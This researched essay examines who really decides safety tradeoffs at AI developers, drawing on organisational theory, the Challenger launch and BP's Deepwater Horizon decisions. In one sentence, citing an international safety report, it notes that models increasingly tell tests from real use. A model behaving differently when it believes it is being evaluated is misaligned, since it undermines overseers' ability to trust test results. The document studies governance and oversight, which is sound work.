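# Who decides safety tradeoffs inside AI developers

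## What is a safety tradeoff, and what does it mean to decide one?

AI developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta, are companies that train large artificial-intelligence models and then use them, sell access to them or give them away. These models write software, answer questions and carry out tasks on computers, and the same abilities can help someone break into a network or build a weapon. A developer can lower such risks by testing for longer, adding safeguards or holding a model back. A safety tradeoff is a choice in which reducing risk means giving up time, money, capability or market position.

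The developers' written rules leave many of these safety tradeoffs open, and outsiders often cannot tell whether an engineer, a safety specialist, a product manager or the chief executive decides them. Sociologists and accident investigators have studied who made such decisions at oil drilling, chemical and drug companies, where disasters and lawsuits gave them access to internal records.

A recent decision at Anthropic illustrates a safety tradeoff. On 30 November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay its newest model. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that the company's misuse classifiers, which filter harmful requests, fell short of the standard it thought a more capable model needed. Anthropic also restricted its employees' use of a frontier model while it strengthened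 its monitoring. The delay would last six weeks, possibly more, while rivals continued to compete.

Delaying a launch can have safety drawbacks as well as commercial ones, at least on Amodei's theory. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that a careful company influences the rest of the industry to adopt better practices, and that it has more influence when it leads. He concedes that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Someone who believes this has safety reasons both to hurry and to wait, so two people who care about safety can disagree about the same launch.

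### From training to release

California's *SB 53* (2025), a statute on large AI developers, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later rounds of adjustment. People also use the term more loosely for the most capable models of the day. Building one from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts.

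To build a model, developers first collect text, images and other data, clean it, and may filter out dangerous knowledge. In pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge that still needs refining. In post-training, people or automatic checks reward good outputs and penalise bad ones, and developers alternate between training and testing until the results meet their specification. They then build a usable system around the model, which might include a chat interface and filters that block harmful requests. Finally, they deploy the system, monitor it and update it. These steps overlap, and testing has no fixed place among them, so developers have to decide which version to test, such as an early one or the final one.

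External deployment gives customers or the public access to a model, while internal deployment is use by the company's own staff and systems, before a public release or without one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) describes how staff often work with versions that have fewer safeguards, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. These versions may have permission to run code or start training runs. Under the California statute, a developer "deploys" a model only when a third party gets it for use, so a company can use a model internally for months before it legally counts as deployed.

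### The choices inside one release

A release involves many smaller choices, and different people can make each of them. The sentence "Anthropic delayed the model" obscures this by describing the company as if it were one person.

Somebody chooses what to test and how long testing lasts. A team that checks only a model's answers about pathogens learns nothing about its skill at hacking, and a team that tests the model without the tools it will later have may misjudge both. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a proposal on the forum LessWrong, separates the length of the testing period from what it blocks (public release, internal use or the training of the next version) and from when it starts. A ten-day period that starts with an early version and blocks only public release is a much weaker rule than one that starts with the final version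 and also blocks internal use. Whoever sets those details decides much of the tradeoff, even if somebody else announces the number of days.

Someone must also decide what counts as a pass. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that performance before deployment does not reliably predict risk in use, and that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. Somebody therefore has to judge what to do with an unclear result. Much depends on the burden of proof, that is, whether safety must be shown before work goes ahead or danger must be shown before it stops. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons, and they treated that doubt as a reason to add safeguards but not to stop the release. A developer may also write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system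 is safe enough for a given setting. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cautions that such an argument cannot exclude unknown risks and may create false confidence.

An executive who fixes the launch date first can unintentionally override all of this, because testing then gets only the time that remains. Amodei did the opposite in November, at least in public, when he said the delay could continue "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January."

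The last element is the power to stop. A developer that finds a risk unacceptable can add safeguards and test again, release to a small group first, halt the deployment, or withdraw a model already on sale. Withdrawal works only while the company still controls the model. Once it has published the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, nobody can recall them. People can also take part in the discussion without having the power to stop a release. Anthropic has given outside evaluators what Johnson reports as "employee-like access", which lets them find things out but does not by itself give them the right to halt a launch.

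### Formal and real authority

The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In their model, the gap between the two comes from information.

They imagine a superior and a subordinate facing several possible projects that look alike at the start. The superior's best project brings her a profit B. The subordinate's best project, which may or may not be the same one, brings him a private benefit b, such as easier work or a better career. Some of the other projects are bad enough that neither person would choose without knowing more. The superior can study the projects, and she learns everything about them with probability E and nothing otherwise. The subordinate learns everything with probability e. The superior holds the formal right to decide throughout.

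If the superior knows the facts, she picks her own favourite, whatever the subordinate wants. If only he knows them, he proposes his favourite and she approves it, because on average his proposal is worth more to her than doing nothing and she has no way to find a better one. This happens with probability (1 − E)e, and in those cases the subordinate has real authority. Her expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of her effort,

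where α, a number above 0 and at most 1, measures how well his favourite project serves her.

Suppose a chief executive has the final say on safeguards but understands only 20% of proposals well enough to judge them (E = 0.2), while a testing team understands 70% well enough (e = 0.7). The executive's own choice prevails in 20% of cases. The team's choice prevails in 0.8 × 0.7, or 56%. In the remaining 0.8 × 0.3, or 24%, neither is informed.

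The same numbers show how little the formal right can matter. It changes the outcome only when both sides know the facts and want different things, and both know the facts in just 0.2 × 0.7, or 14%, of cases. If the company gave the testing team the last word and everyone worked exactly as hard as before, the team's share of decisions would rise from 56% to 70%, but at most one decision in seven would turn out differently.

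Applying this to AI requires two cautions. First, the informed subordinate need not be the safety team. If the product group understands the AI model best, or simply writes the proposal, the 56% belongs to the product group. Second, in Aghion and Tirole's model, no project goes ahead when nobody knows the facts. At a company that has set a launch date, the launch may go ahead unless someone objects, in which case the 24% belongs to whoever set the date.

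The model's second result is that the subordinate puts less effort into learning the facts when the superior informs herself and overrules him more often. He works because he may get his way, so his work is worth less to him when that becomes less likely. He keeps working until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − E)b, which shrinks as E grows. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that his chance of learning the facts is proportional to 1 − E and that the executive triples her attention.

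| | E = 0.2, e = 0.7 | E = 0.6, e = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| Superior's choice prevails | 20% | 60% |
| Subordinate's choice prevails | 56% | 14% |
| Nobody is informed | 24% | 26% |

She now controls most decisions, and the share of decisions in which nobody knows the facts has risen slightly. That share could fall under other assumptions about effort, but he always pays less attention as she pays more, which offsets part of the gain.

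Executives still have reason to check some safety work closely. Aghion and Tirole distinguish their case, which concerns initiative, from ordinary monitoring, where everyone knows in advance which actions are wrong, such as embezzlement, and closer checking improves behaviour. Safety work involves both. Checking that a team ran the required tests is monitoring, but looking for dangers nobody has listed takes initiative, and a team that expects to lose every argument has less reason to look.

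It may also have less reason to report what it already knows. A subordinate who briefs his superior makes it easier for her to learn the rest and overrule him. In the model, he gains from briefing her only if β, the share of his benefit he can expect when she chooses, is greater than e. If e is 0.7, β must be above 0.7, so their interests have to be rather close.

Real authority also moves down the hierarchy when the superior is overloaded or in a hurry. A manager with many teams has less attention for each, and Aghion and Tirole show that the more urgent a decision is, the sooner she stops investigating and approves the proposal in front of her. A manager could easily face both conditions in the week before a launch. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI that helps managers make decisions, concludes that software can also acquire real authority when it proposes the options and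 frames the tradeoffs, even though managers keep the formal sign-off.

Information is only one source of power at work, and sociologists who have studied engineers describe others. But information alone is enough to make a job title poor evidence of who decided.

### Thin governance

Aghion and Tirole assume that nobody can write down in advance what to do in every situation. A contract can still name the person who will choose. Under thin governance, the rules leave open who decides, what evidence the decision should rest on, or who can overrule it.

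California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, their internal governance practices. The framework must also describe how they review their risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or to use it extensively inside the company. These requirements don't specify who must make the decision or give anyone in the company a veto. A developer could comply with a framework that names one accountable officer or one that refers to "senior leadership".

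Some frameworks are close to the second kind. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 25% for disclosure of its governance structure. In its framework, that developer set out three stages, "plan; evaluate and mitigate; and decide", and promised to involve senior decision-makers, but gave too little detail about which bodies those were.

Legal duties apply mainly when a system leaves the company, not when it is used internally. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that outsiders know far less about how developers decide on internal use than about how they decide on public releases. Some researchers it cites suspect that internal governance for these decisions may be largely absent, but governance that was kept secret would look much the same to outsiders.

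When the rules about who decides are thin, formal authority is unclear, but someone may still be in charge. Any real authority then comes from outside the rules, and finding it requires looking at actual decisions.

### What counts as evidence of who decided

Political scientists and sociologists argued over this problem in the 1950s and 1960s, while trying to establish who ran American cities. In *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, the sociologist G. William Domhoff describes three methods that came out of the debate. A researcher can look at who holds the important posts, ask insiders whom they consider powerful, or trace who gets their way in particular decisions. In Dallas, all three methods identified the same people. They may not do so in a company, and the first is nearly useless when the question is whether the people with the titles have control.

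The political scientist Robert Dahl (1958), in *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model*, warned that if the official leaders turn out not to be in control, a theorist can always posit hidden leaders behind them, and more behind those, until no fact could prove the theory wrong. The claim that "the business side" really decides everything at an AI developer can become untestable in the same way, so it needs a named decision and some possible finding that would count against it.

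Documents are the first evidence to consider, but some show more than others. A published policy establishes who has formal authority and little else. Emails, minutes and dated approvals from before the launch can show who proposed what and who gave way, and the people who wrote them didn't yet know how the launch would turn out.

In May 2026, during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, the company's former chief technology officer, Mira Murati, gave a deposition about its chief executive, Sam Altman. According to Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*, Murati testified that Altman was not telling the truth when he told her the legal team had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. Because lying under oath carries a penalty, her testimony is strong evidence of what she believed, but it is weaker evidence of what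 Altman knew. The jury rejected the suit, as Tabios (2026) reported in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, but the verdict adds little evidence about Murati's claim because the suit was about OpenAI's move away from its original non-profit form.

Accounts from several people are stronger evidence when they agree and the people did not get the story from one another. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported the same November delay as Johnson. Both articles rest on Amodei's essay, so they count here as one account, from the head of the company. In the passages Johnson quotes, Amodei writes "we" throughout ("we found" the classifiers inadequate, "we" paused the release), so it is unclear who found the problem, who proposed the delay, and whether anyone argued against it.

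Disputes are the best evidence of who has real authority, because formal and real authority look the same while everyone agrees. When a safety team wants two more weeks before a launch and the product group objects, the team has real authority over that choice if it gets the extra time, and not otherwise. But the record of disputes can mislead. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that Dahl's way of studying power missed control over what comes up for decision. Aghion and Tirole make a related point about counting how often superiors overrule their staff, which is that people tend not to make proposals they know will fail. If a company's executives have never overruled the safety team, the team may be very powerful, or it may have stopped asking for things it expects them to reject.

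## What gives engineers power over safety decisions, and what takes it away?

Aghion and Tirole argue that real authority comes from information, so whoever knows the facts tends to prevail. Sociologists who have studied engineers and technicians agree that knowledge matters but disagree about when it is enough to win an argument with a manager.

### Being the only one who can fix it

In the 1950s the French sociologist Michel Crozier studied the factories of France's state tobacco monopoly, where written rules governed almost everything. Jobs were assigned by seniority, and supervisors could do little to reward or punish anyone. But no rule could determine when a machine would break down. Only the maintenance workers knew how to repair the machines, and production stopped until they did. They kept their knowledge to themselves, and the blueprints had disappeared from the plants, so nobody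 else could check their work. Operators and supervisors depended on them, even though they had no formal authority over production.

Crozier concluded in *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter of his 1964 book on French bureaucracy, that people who control an uncertainty gain power over everyone it affects, and gain more when few other uncertainties remain. Experts therefore have the most power in organisations that regulate everything else, but only "as long as their own task cannot be rationalized", as when a mechanic's repairs have not yet been written up in a manual that would make the mechanic replaceable.

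Hickson, Hinings and colleagues (1971) applied the idea to whole departments in *A Strategic Contingencies' Theory of Intraorganizational Power*. In their theory, a department has power when it copes with an uncertainty that causes problems for other departments, when no one else could do so, and when the others' work depends on it. Facing an uncertainty is not enough, so a sales department that cannot predict demand has little power.

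The group tested the theory in small breweries and packaging factories because their departments were similar and easy to compare. Hickson recalled clear results in *Power and Uncertainty in Organizations* (1989). Later support was weaker. Saunders studied 54 administrators at five universities in *The Strategic Contingencies Theory Of Power* (1990) and found partial support for a modified version. Breweries and universities also differ from organizations that decide whether to launch something dangerous.

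Suppose that only one team at an AI developer can judge whether a new model would help someone make a pathogen. On this theory, the team has power as long as the company needs its answer before launching. It loses that power if the company turns the team's tests into a script that anyone can run, hires an outside firm to do the same work, or becomes willing to launch without an answer. Crozier's point about scarcity also suggests a limit on the team's power. The tobacco factories had one large uncertainty, but an AI developer has many, including whether the next training run will work and whether a rival will launch first. The people who can resolve those uncertainties have power too, and they may want to go faster.

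### The night before Challenger

Engineers can understand a danger better than anyone else in the company and still be overruled. On 28 January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the solid rocket boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built for NASA. Rubber rings called O-rings should have sealed the joint.

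Thiokol's engineers had tried to stop the launch the evening before, in a teleconference with NASA whose main participants later testified to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. Forecasters expected the temperature to fall as low as 18°F overnight and to be about 26°F at launch. On the coldest previous flight, a year earlier, the O-rings had been at 53°F. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer who had inspected the boosters from that flight, had found jet-black grease between the rings, a sign that hot gas had got past the first seal. He argued that cold, hard rubber would take longer to close the gap, and compared it to plugging a crack with a brick instead of a sponge.

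Someone on the call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he could not. Someone else pointed out that gas had also got past a seal on a flight launched at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the colder flight had left much more soot. He had been trying to get more data since October but had none.

Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, still recommended against launching below 53°F. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineering manager, said the recommendation appalled him but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. That gave Thiokol a veto as long as it stuck to its recommendation. Its managers asked for a five-minute private discussion, which lasted about thirty minutes.

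Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson kept objecting. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, Boisjoly showed them his photographs, and each stopped when he saw he was getting nowhere. Jerry Mason, the senior manager present, said they had to make a management decision. According to Boisjoly, Mason asked Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Mason, Lund and two other managers then decided among themselves, and Thiokol told NASA that it supported the launch.

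Lund later testified that Thiokol had always had to show NASA it was ready to fly, but that on this evening "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". In The Public's Radio's *40 years after Challenger*, Brian Russell, a Thiokol programme manager at the time, calls that impossible, because it means showing that the seal is going to fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the Commission, noticed that a proof that damaged joints always fail would have been wrong, because five earlier joints had leaked gas or eroded without failing. But those five successes were also weak evidence of safety, since if damaged joints failed one time in ten, five in a row would still hold 59% of the time (0.9⁵). With so little evidence either way, whichever side had to prove its case was likely to lose.

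Hickson's distinction between facing an uncertainty and coping with it fits this evening. The engineers knew more about the O-rings than anyone else on the call, but they could not resolve the uncertainty, and the managers did not need them to proceed. Calling the choice a management decision also moved it to a group in which the engineers had no vote. Boisjoly accepted this, testifying that managers had the right to hear an engineer and then decide for themselves.

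The people with formal authority over the launch took no part. Stanley Reinartz, who managed the shuttle project at NASA's Marshall centre, confirmed to the Commission that he had decided not to refer the matter to the next level. The Commission thought it highly unlikely that the senior officials would have launched if they had known all the facts. Middle managers at NASA and Thiokol held the real authority that night, partly because they controlled what their superiors heard.

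### How a warning becomes normal

After years studying the records of the disaster, the sociologist Diane Vaughan came to think that it had not originated in the teleconference. In a passage quoted in Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, she wrote that engineering analysis and a run of successful flights had convinced both engineers and managers that the joint was safe enough, so no one "was playing 'Russian roulette'". Her finding contradicted the common account that managers under pressure had knowingly gambled with the crew's lives.

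She called the process the normalization of deviance. A booster came back with damage nobody had predicted. The engineers studied it, found what they considered a comfortable safety margin, and recommended flying again. When the next flight returned safely, that amount of damage became normal, and only something worse would count as a warning. *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* (Hond, 2025) describes how repeated fixes, such as a heat-resistant putty, seemed to work because the shuttle kept coming back.

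The Challenger Commission found that NASA put a launch constraint on the booster joint after serious erosion in 1985. The constraint should have prevented further flights until someone dealt with the problem, but Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, waived it for six consecutive flights. The senior officials who reviewed Challenger's readiness didn't know about the constraint or the waivers.

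In Vaughan's account, the engineers themselves had helped to make the damage normal. One of Boisjoly's charts that evening listed the reasons for continuing to fly, and he testified that these reasons had reassured him as long as launches stayed within past experience. By January 1986, he had to persuade people that a problem they had all accepted at 53°F was unacceptable at 26°F. Engineers who approve a small exception make the next objection harder to win, even if nobody ever overrules them.

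### Who set the schedule

Charles Perrow, another sociologist, thought this put too little blame on the people in charge. He was best known for arguing that some technologies are bound to have accidents. *Taming Prometheus* (Silbey, 2009), a review of research on safety and organisations, explains his reasoning. In a complex system, small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw, and if the parts are also tightly linked, operators have too little time or slack to recover. Perrow also asked who chooses to run such systems and at what pace, and answered that people at the top set production goals and everyone else adapts to them.

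In an afterword to the 1999 edition of his book *Normal Accidents*, Perrow objected that Vaughan had used culture to explain the Challenger launch when she should have used power. *How safety culture can make us think* (Le Coze, 2019) quotes his remark that this misses a great deal. On Perrow's reading, NASA managers wanted to launch and pressured a contractor, whose managers overruled their engineers. If the engineers saw the danger and were overruled by people with more power, the launch can be explained without a theory of how people come to see danger as normal.

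The testimony gives him some support. Boisjoly said that no engineer spoke in favour of launching, before or after the private discussion. But Mason testified that NASA's remarks had made little difference to his thinking, and that the managers had considered a point they had earlier missed, that O-rings with large pieces cut out had still sealed in tests. One can doubt Mason, since he had good reason to say this, but it is hard to tell whether he knew the argument was weak or believed it because it suited him.

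Vaughan also recognised outside pressures, telling Times Higher Education that they trickle down through an organisation in "subtle and insidious ways", but she disagrees with Perrow about their effect. In her account they change what people believe, while in his they determine whose beliefs count. Her account better explains the years before 1986, when engineers recommended flying with a damaged joint and nobody had to overrule them, and his better explains the last half hour. The difference matters for preventing a repetition, because a stronger safety team would have made little difference on flights that its own engineers thought acceptable, and training people to notice normalization would have done little for Boisjoly, who had already noticed it.

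### When decisions move to the experts

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, studied why aircraft carriers, air traffic control and some nuclear plants had so few accidents despite doing dangerous work every day. They called these high-reliability organisations. They reported that even a sailor of the lowest rank on a carrier's flight deck could halt flight operations on seeing a hazard.

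Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe later named five habits that set these organisations apart, which JPT's *Group Decision Making* summarises for petroleum engineers. Members look for signs of failure, distrust simple explanations, keep track of front-line work, and prepare to recover from surprises. They also defer to expertise in a crisis. Routine decisions follow the formal hierarchy, but when something goes wrong, the decision moves to whoever understands the problem, regardless of rank.

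Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, asked for something similar on the afternoon before Challenger's launch, when he told his colleagues in Utah that the launch temperature should be "an engineering decision, not a program management decision". The engineers held that decision for a few hours, until Mason took it back. Weick and Sutcliffe's rule applies most clearly to emergencies, though, and a launch decision seldom looks like one, because nothing has gone wrong yet and the disadvantages of waiting are much easier to see than the danger.

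The evidence for high-reliability theory is mixed. According to Silbey, one comparison found that norms differed less between ranks in high-reliability organisations than is usual elsewhere, which fits the idea that rank matters less there. But *Organizing Maintenance Work At Two American Nuclear Power Plants* (Bourrier, 1996) found that the two plants pursued reliability in quite different ways.

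Scott Sagan, a political scientist, ran a harder test using declassified records on American nuclear weapons. He found repeated near misses in a system that looked highly reliable because no weapon had ever gone off by accident. In 1968 a bomber carrying four nuclear bombs crashed in Greenland. The Air Force kept armed bombers in the air as a back-up in case of attack, so a precaution had created the danger. Sagan also found that rival units hid their mistakes from each other for fear of blame and publicity, and that officers learned little from one incident to the next.

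Silbey's more basic complaint is that when an organisation with the right features has an accident, supporters of the theory tend to blame poor management or redefine reliability. Early versions of the theory ruled out learning by trial and error, but later ones recommended it. A theory that can explain away any accident this way can't be disproved, which is the same weakness Dahl warned about in claims of hidden rulers.

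A fifth explanation is the reporting line, the chain of managers who set a person's tasks, pay and promotion. Andrew Hopkins, who studied the 2010 Gulf of Mexico blowout, argues that engineers who answer to a commercial manager will attend to commercial results. Robert Jackall described managers in the chemical industry as similarly dependent on their bosses.

### The argument over "safety culture"

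Companies and investigators also often blame accidents on a poor safety culture. Silbey counted more than 2,250 articles that used the phrase "safety culture" between 2000 and 2007, up from 570 in the previous decade and none before 1980. She objects that most of this writing ignores power. It assumes that everyone in a company shares one interest in safety, then measures the attitudes of the workers with the least say over budgets, staffing and deadlines, and blames those attitudes if an accident follows.

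After the 1984 gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, a spokesman for the American chemical industry pointed to differences in "safety culture" between the United States and other countries. Eight months later, the company's sister plant in West Virginia had a similar accident, and inspectors then found hundreds of longstanding violations there.

Silbey argues that people low in the hierarchy often have critical information but cannot get their superiors to believe it, though she accepts that habits and shared beliefs also affect safety. She would rather have groups with competing interests that are strong enough to check one another, and she thinks regulators, courts, unions and insurers once provided some of these checks from outside.

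Those who find safety culture a useful concept have several answers to Silbey. Le Coze notes that Barry Turner, Nick Pidgeon and David Blockley, who wrote some of the first academic work on safety culture in 1989, warned against powerful people using their influence to stifle criticism. On this view, Silbey is attacking the crude version of the idea that consultants sold to industry. Stian Antonsen, who wants to combine the study of culture with the study of power, has supplied evidence against that version. Workers on an offshore platform gave fairly good answers to a safety-culture questionnaire shortly before a near-catastrophe, but the inquiry afterwards found much worse conditions.

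Patrick Hudson, who helped develop a ladder of stages from bad safety cultures to good ones, offers a practical defence, arguing that academics' fine distinctions are too fragile to build a working system on. The psychologist James Reason thought an ideal safety culture would keep an organisation moving towards safety whatever its leader's personality or its current commercial worries. Such a culture would be valuable at an AI developer with weak governance, because good habits could cover what the rules leave out. But a company whose chief executive cares about safety will look as though it has a good safety culture, and nobody will know whether it does until the chief executive changes or money runs short.

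### What each explanation predicts at an AI developer

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that lessons from past disasters apply to AI because computing companies already share many of the preconditions, such as constant rush and a dislike of bad news. One of their cases shows that developers can make a harmful choice even when nobody disputes it or overrules a safety specialist. The developers of a healthcare model used past spending as a measure of how ill patients were. American hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on other patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers were worried about bias but did not see that this measure would cause it, so whoever picked it made the safety decision without knowing it.

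The explanations lead to different predictions about disputes. They differ most when specialists want to stop, executives want to go ahead, and nobody else can do the specialists' work.

| Explanation | What one would see | Is scarce expertise enough to stop a launch? | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of uncertainty (Crozier, Hickson) | A team loses influence once others can run its tests | Yes, if the launch cannot go ahead without the team's answer | Executives routinely overrule experts they cannot replace or do without |
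| Normalization (Vaughan) | A worrying result gets an exception, and later releases treat it as ordinary | Only if the experts still find the result worrying | Staff thought the risk unacceptable all along |
| Production goals (Perrow) | Executives set the date, and testing shrinks to fit | No, unless executives are willing to wait | Specialists often delay launches that executives want |
| High reliability (Weick, Sutcliffe, Roberts, La Porte) | In a crisis, the best-informed person decides, whatever their rank | Yes, if executives recognise the problem as urgent | Rank still decides urgent cases |
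| Reporting line (Hopkins) | The same experts win more often after they stop answering to the product group | Not if their own manager is responsible for the launch date | Changing whom they answer to makes no difference |

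## Who decided safety questions in oil drilling companies?

Andrew Hopkins based his argument about reporting lines on one accident. On 20 April 2010, oil and gas escaped from the Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico and exploded on the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon, killing 11 people. Investigators obtained the companies' emails, test data and testimony, so outsiders can follow the decisions before the explosion almost hour by hour.

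BP held the rights to the well and designed it. It rented the rig and its crew from Transocean and hired Halliburton to cement the well. *BP and the Deepwater Horizon Disaster of 2010* (Ingersoll, Locke and Reavis, 2011) reports that 79 of the 126 people on board worked for Transocean and only seven for BP. Two BP employees, the well site leaders, directed the work and kept in touch with BP's engineers in Houston. BP had expected the well to take 51 days and cost $96 million. By 20 April the rig had been there for 80 days, at about $533,000 a day.

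Oil deep underground is under great pressure, and drillers hold it back with a heavy fluid called mud. If the mud is too light, oil and gas enter the well, and if it is too heavy, it cracks the surrounding rock and leaks away. The crew also lines the hole with steel tubes, called casing, and pumps cement into the gap between the casing and the rock.

On 9 April, drilling mud cracked the rock near the bottom of the Macondo well. The crew plugged the cracks, but BP's engineers now worried above all that the cement would leak away too. *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, by President Obama's National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, describes their response. They used little cement, pumped it slowly, and circulated about 350 barrels of mud beforehand instead of the 2,760 needed for a full clean-out. Each choice protected the fragile rock but made a poor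 seal more likely.

### Six centralizers

Centralizers hold the casing in the middle of the hole. If the casing sits to one side, cement flows up the wider gap and can leave channels of mud in the narrower one, and gas can later escape through those channels. BP's January 2010 plan called for at least 11 centralizers. When Brian Morel, a BP engineer, went to order them at the end of March, the supplier had six in stock, and the team settled for those.

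The Commission's *Chief Counsel's Report* (2011) gives the fullest account of what followed. On 15 April Jesse Gagliano, a Halliburton engineer who worked on the same floor as BP's team in Houston, ran a computer model which predicted that six centralizers would leave channels. The model still predicted significant channeling with ten, and less with 21. John Guide, the BP manager in charge of the well's operations, was out of the office. Gregg Walz, who led the drilling engineers, got permission from Guide's boss, David Sims, to fly 15 more centralizers to the rig.

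Guide reversed the decision the next day. The new centralizers had separate collars, which he thought might slip off or jam the casing on its way down. He also pointed out that installing them would take ten hours. Sims agreed with him, and Walz apologised for the "miss-step" of ordering them. Sims outranked Guide, but he approved 21 centralizers one day and six the next, accepting the proposal he was given each time. Aghion and Tirole's model predicts that a superior who knows less than his subordinates will accept their proposals. In practice Guide decided this question, and the Commission calls him the team's "de facto leader".

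BP did not tell Halliburton. Gagliano heard from a colleague on the rig, asked BP to confirm it and got no answer. On 18 April he ran the model again, and it predicted a "SEVERE" potential for gas flow. At nine that evening he attached the result to an email about cementing procedures. The crew had been installing the casing since before dawn. The next morning he mentioned the channeling to Walz, who mentioned it to Guide, and BP went ahead. Gagliano did not press it, and later told congressional investigators that he had not expected a problem controlling the well. The technician who had flown out to install the centralizers was also worried and called his supervisor, who told him that a contractor does what BP's representative on the rig requests.

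It is unclear how much the missing centralizers mattered. Gagliano's last model was based on seven evenly spaced centralizers and the wrong reservoir pressure. The Chief Counsel did not accept Halliburton's claim that the shortage caused the cement to fail, or BP's claim that it probably made no difference.

How BP made the decision is much clearer. BP had a written procedure, called management of change, that required a risk analysis and approvals before a team departed from its approved plan. Nobody used it when deciding about the centralizers. Once drilling had begun, BP largely let the team, and Guide in particular, decide whether a choice needed formal analysis. Brett Cocales, another BP engineer, wrote to Morel that day, "who cares, it's done, end of story", and added that Guide was right about the balance of risk and reward.

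### The cancelled cement log

Halliburton finished pumping the cement soon after midnight on 20 April. BP could have checked the result with a cement bond log, in which technicians lower an instrument into the well and use sound to test whether there is solid cement around the casing. BP had already flown a team from another contractor, Schlumberger, to the rig to run the log. It would have cost about $128,000, plus $178,000 for roughly eight hours of rig time.

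BP sent the technicians home that morning. As the well's operator, it had the right to do so, and it was following a written rule. Five days earlier, Mark Hafle, a senior BP drilling engineer, had drawn up a decision tree based only on whether fluid leaked away during the cementing. The crew got back as much fluid as it pumped in, so BP's team declared the cementing a success on its 7:30 call with the contractors and cancelled the log.

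The returning fluid showed that the cement had not disappeared into cracks in the rock, but it gave little or no evidence of where the cement had settled, whether mud had contaminated it, or whether it contained channels. The engineers had spent ten days worrying about losses into the rock, and they wrote a rule that tested only for those.

There is no record of anyone objecting on the call. Gagliano later said that he would have recommended a log because of the missing centralizers, but that he "was never asked". Another BP engineer, who had expected to receive the data, emailed Morel that day to ask why there was no log, but BP had already made its decision.

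The Chief Counsel concedes that most operators would not have run a log at this stage, but argues that BP should have, because the cement job was unusually difficult and BP's next steps relied heavily on it. However, a log can't be used to check the cement inside the bottom section of the casing, and the investigators think the oil came through there. A log might have shown channels outside the casing and still missed part of the failure.

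### The pressure test

Cancelling the log left one direct check on the cement, the negative pressure test. In this test, the crew replaces some of the heavy mud with seawater, releases the remaining pressure and closes the well. The pressure then stays at zero if the cement has sealed the well, and rises if something is leaking in.

At about five o'clock that afternoon the crew could not get the pressure in the drill pipe below roughly 260 pounds per square inch, and when they closed the pipe it climbed to 1,262. They noticed fluid leaking past a rubber seal, tightened the seal and tried again. The pressure fell to zero, then rose to 773. On the third attempt it fell to zero, then rose to 1,400.

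Jason Anderson, a senior member of Transocean's drilling crew, said the pressure below the rubber seal was higher because heavy mud above was pushing on the seal. He called this the bladder effect and told BP's well site leaders, Bob Kaluza and Don Vidrine, that it happened all the time. Every industry expert the Chief Counsel's team spoke to said no such effect exists.

Vidrine insisted on another test, using a separate pipe called the kill line. Nothing flowed from it for half an hour. But the drill pipe still showed a pressure of 1,400 psi, and the two pipes ran to the same space, so their readings should have matched. A thick fluid may have clogged the kill line. BP had used an unusually large amount of this fluid in the well so that it could later dump the fluid at sea without treating it as hazardous waste. At eight o'clock the group declared the test a success and began removing more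 mud, and the first explosion came at 9:49.

Industry practice gave the well site leaders, Vidrine and Kaluza, the final say on whether a test had passed, though the crew could stop work if it saw a danger. The two men held the formal authority, but Anderson had much of the real authority because they accepted his explanation. Vidrine had doubts and got a second test before he gave in. He still kept asking about the 1,400 psi reading for so long that, by his account, the crew found it funny. Neither man seems to have called Houston for advice. When Hafle called shortly before nine, Vidrine told him that there had been problems with the test but that they had resolved them. Hafle had the rig's data on his screen, and investigators found no sign that anyone onshore followed up.

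Anderson and the driller who reportedly backed him up both died that night. The accounts of what they said come from three BP employees, whose company had reason to blame Transocean. But Kaluza seems to have believed the explanation, since he was still defending it in an email to BP's management after the accident. He told BP's investigators that if Anderson had seen the effect so many times, it must be real.

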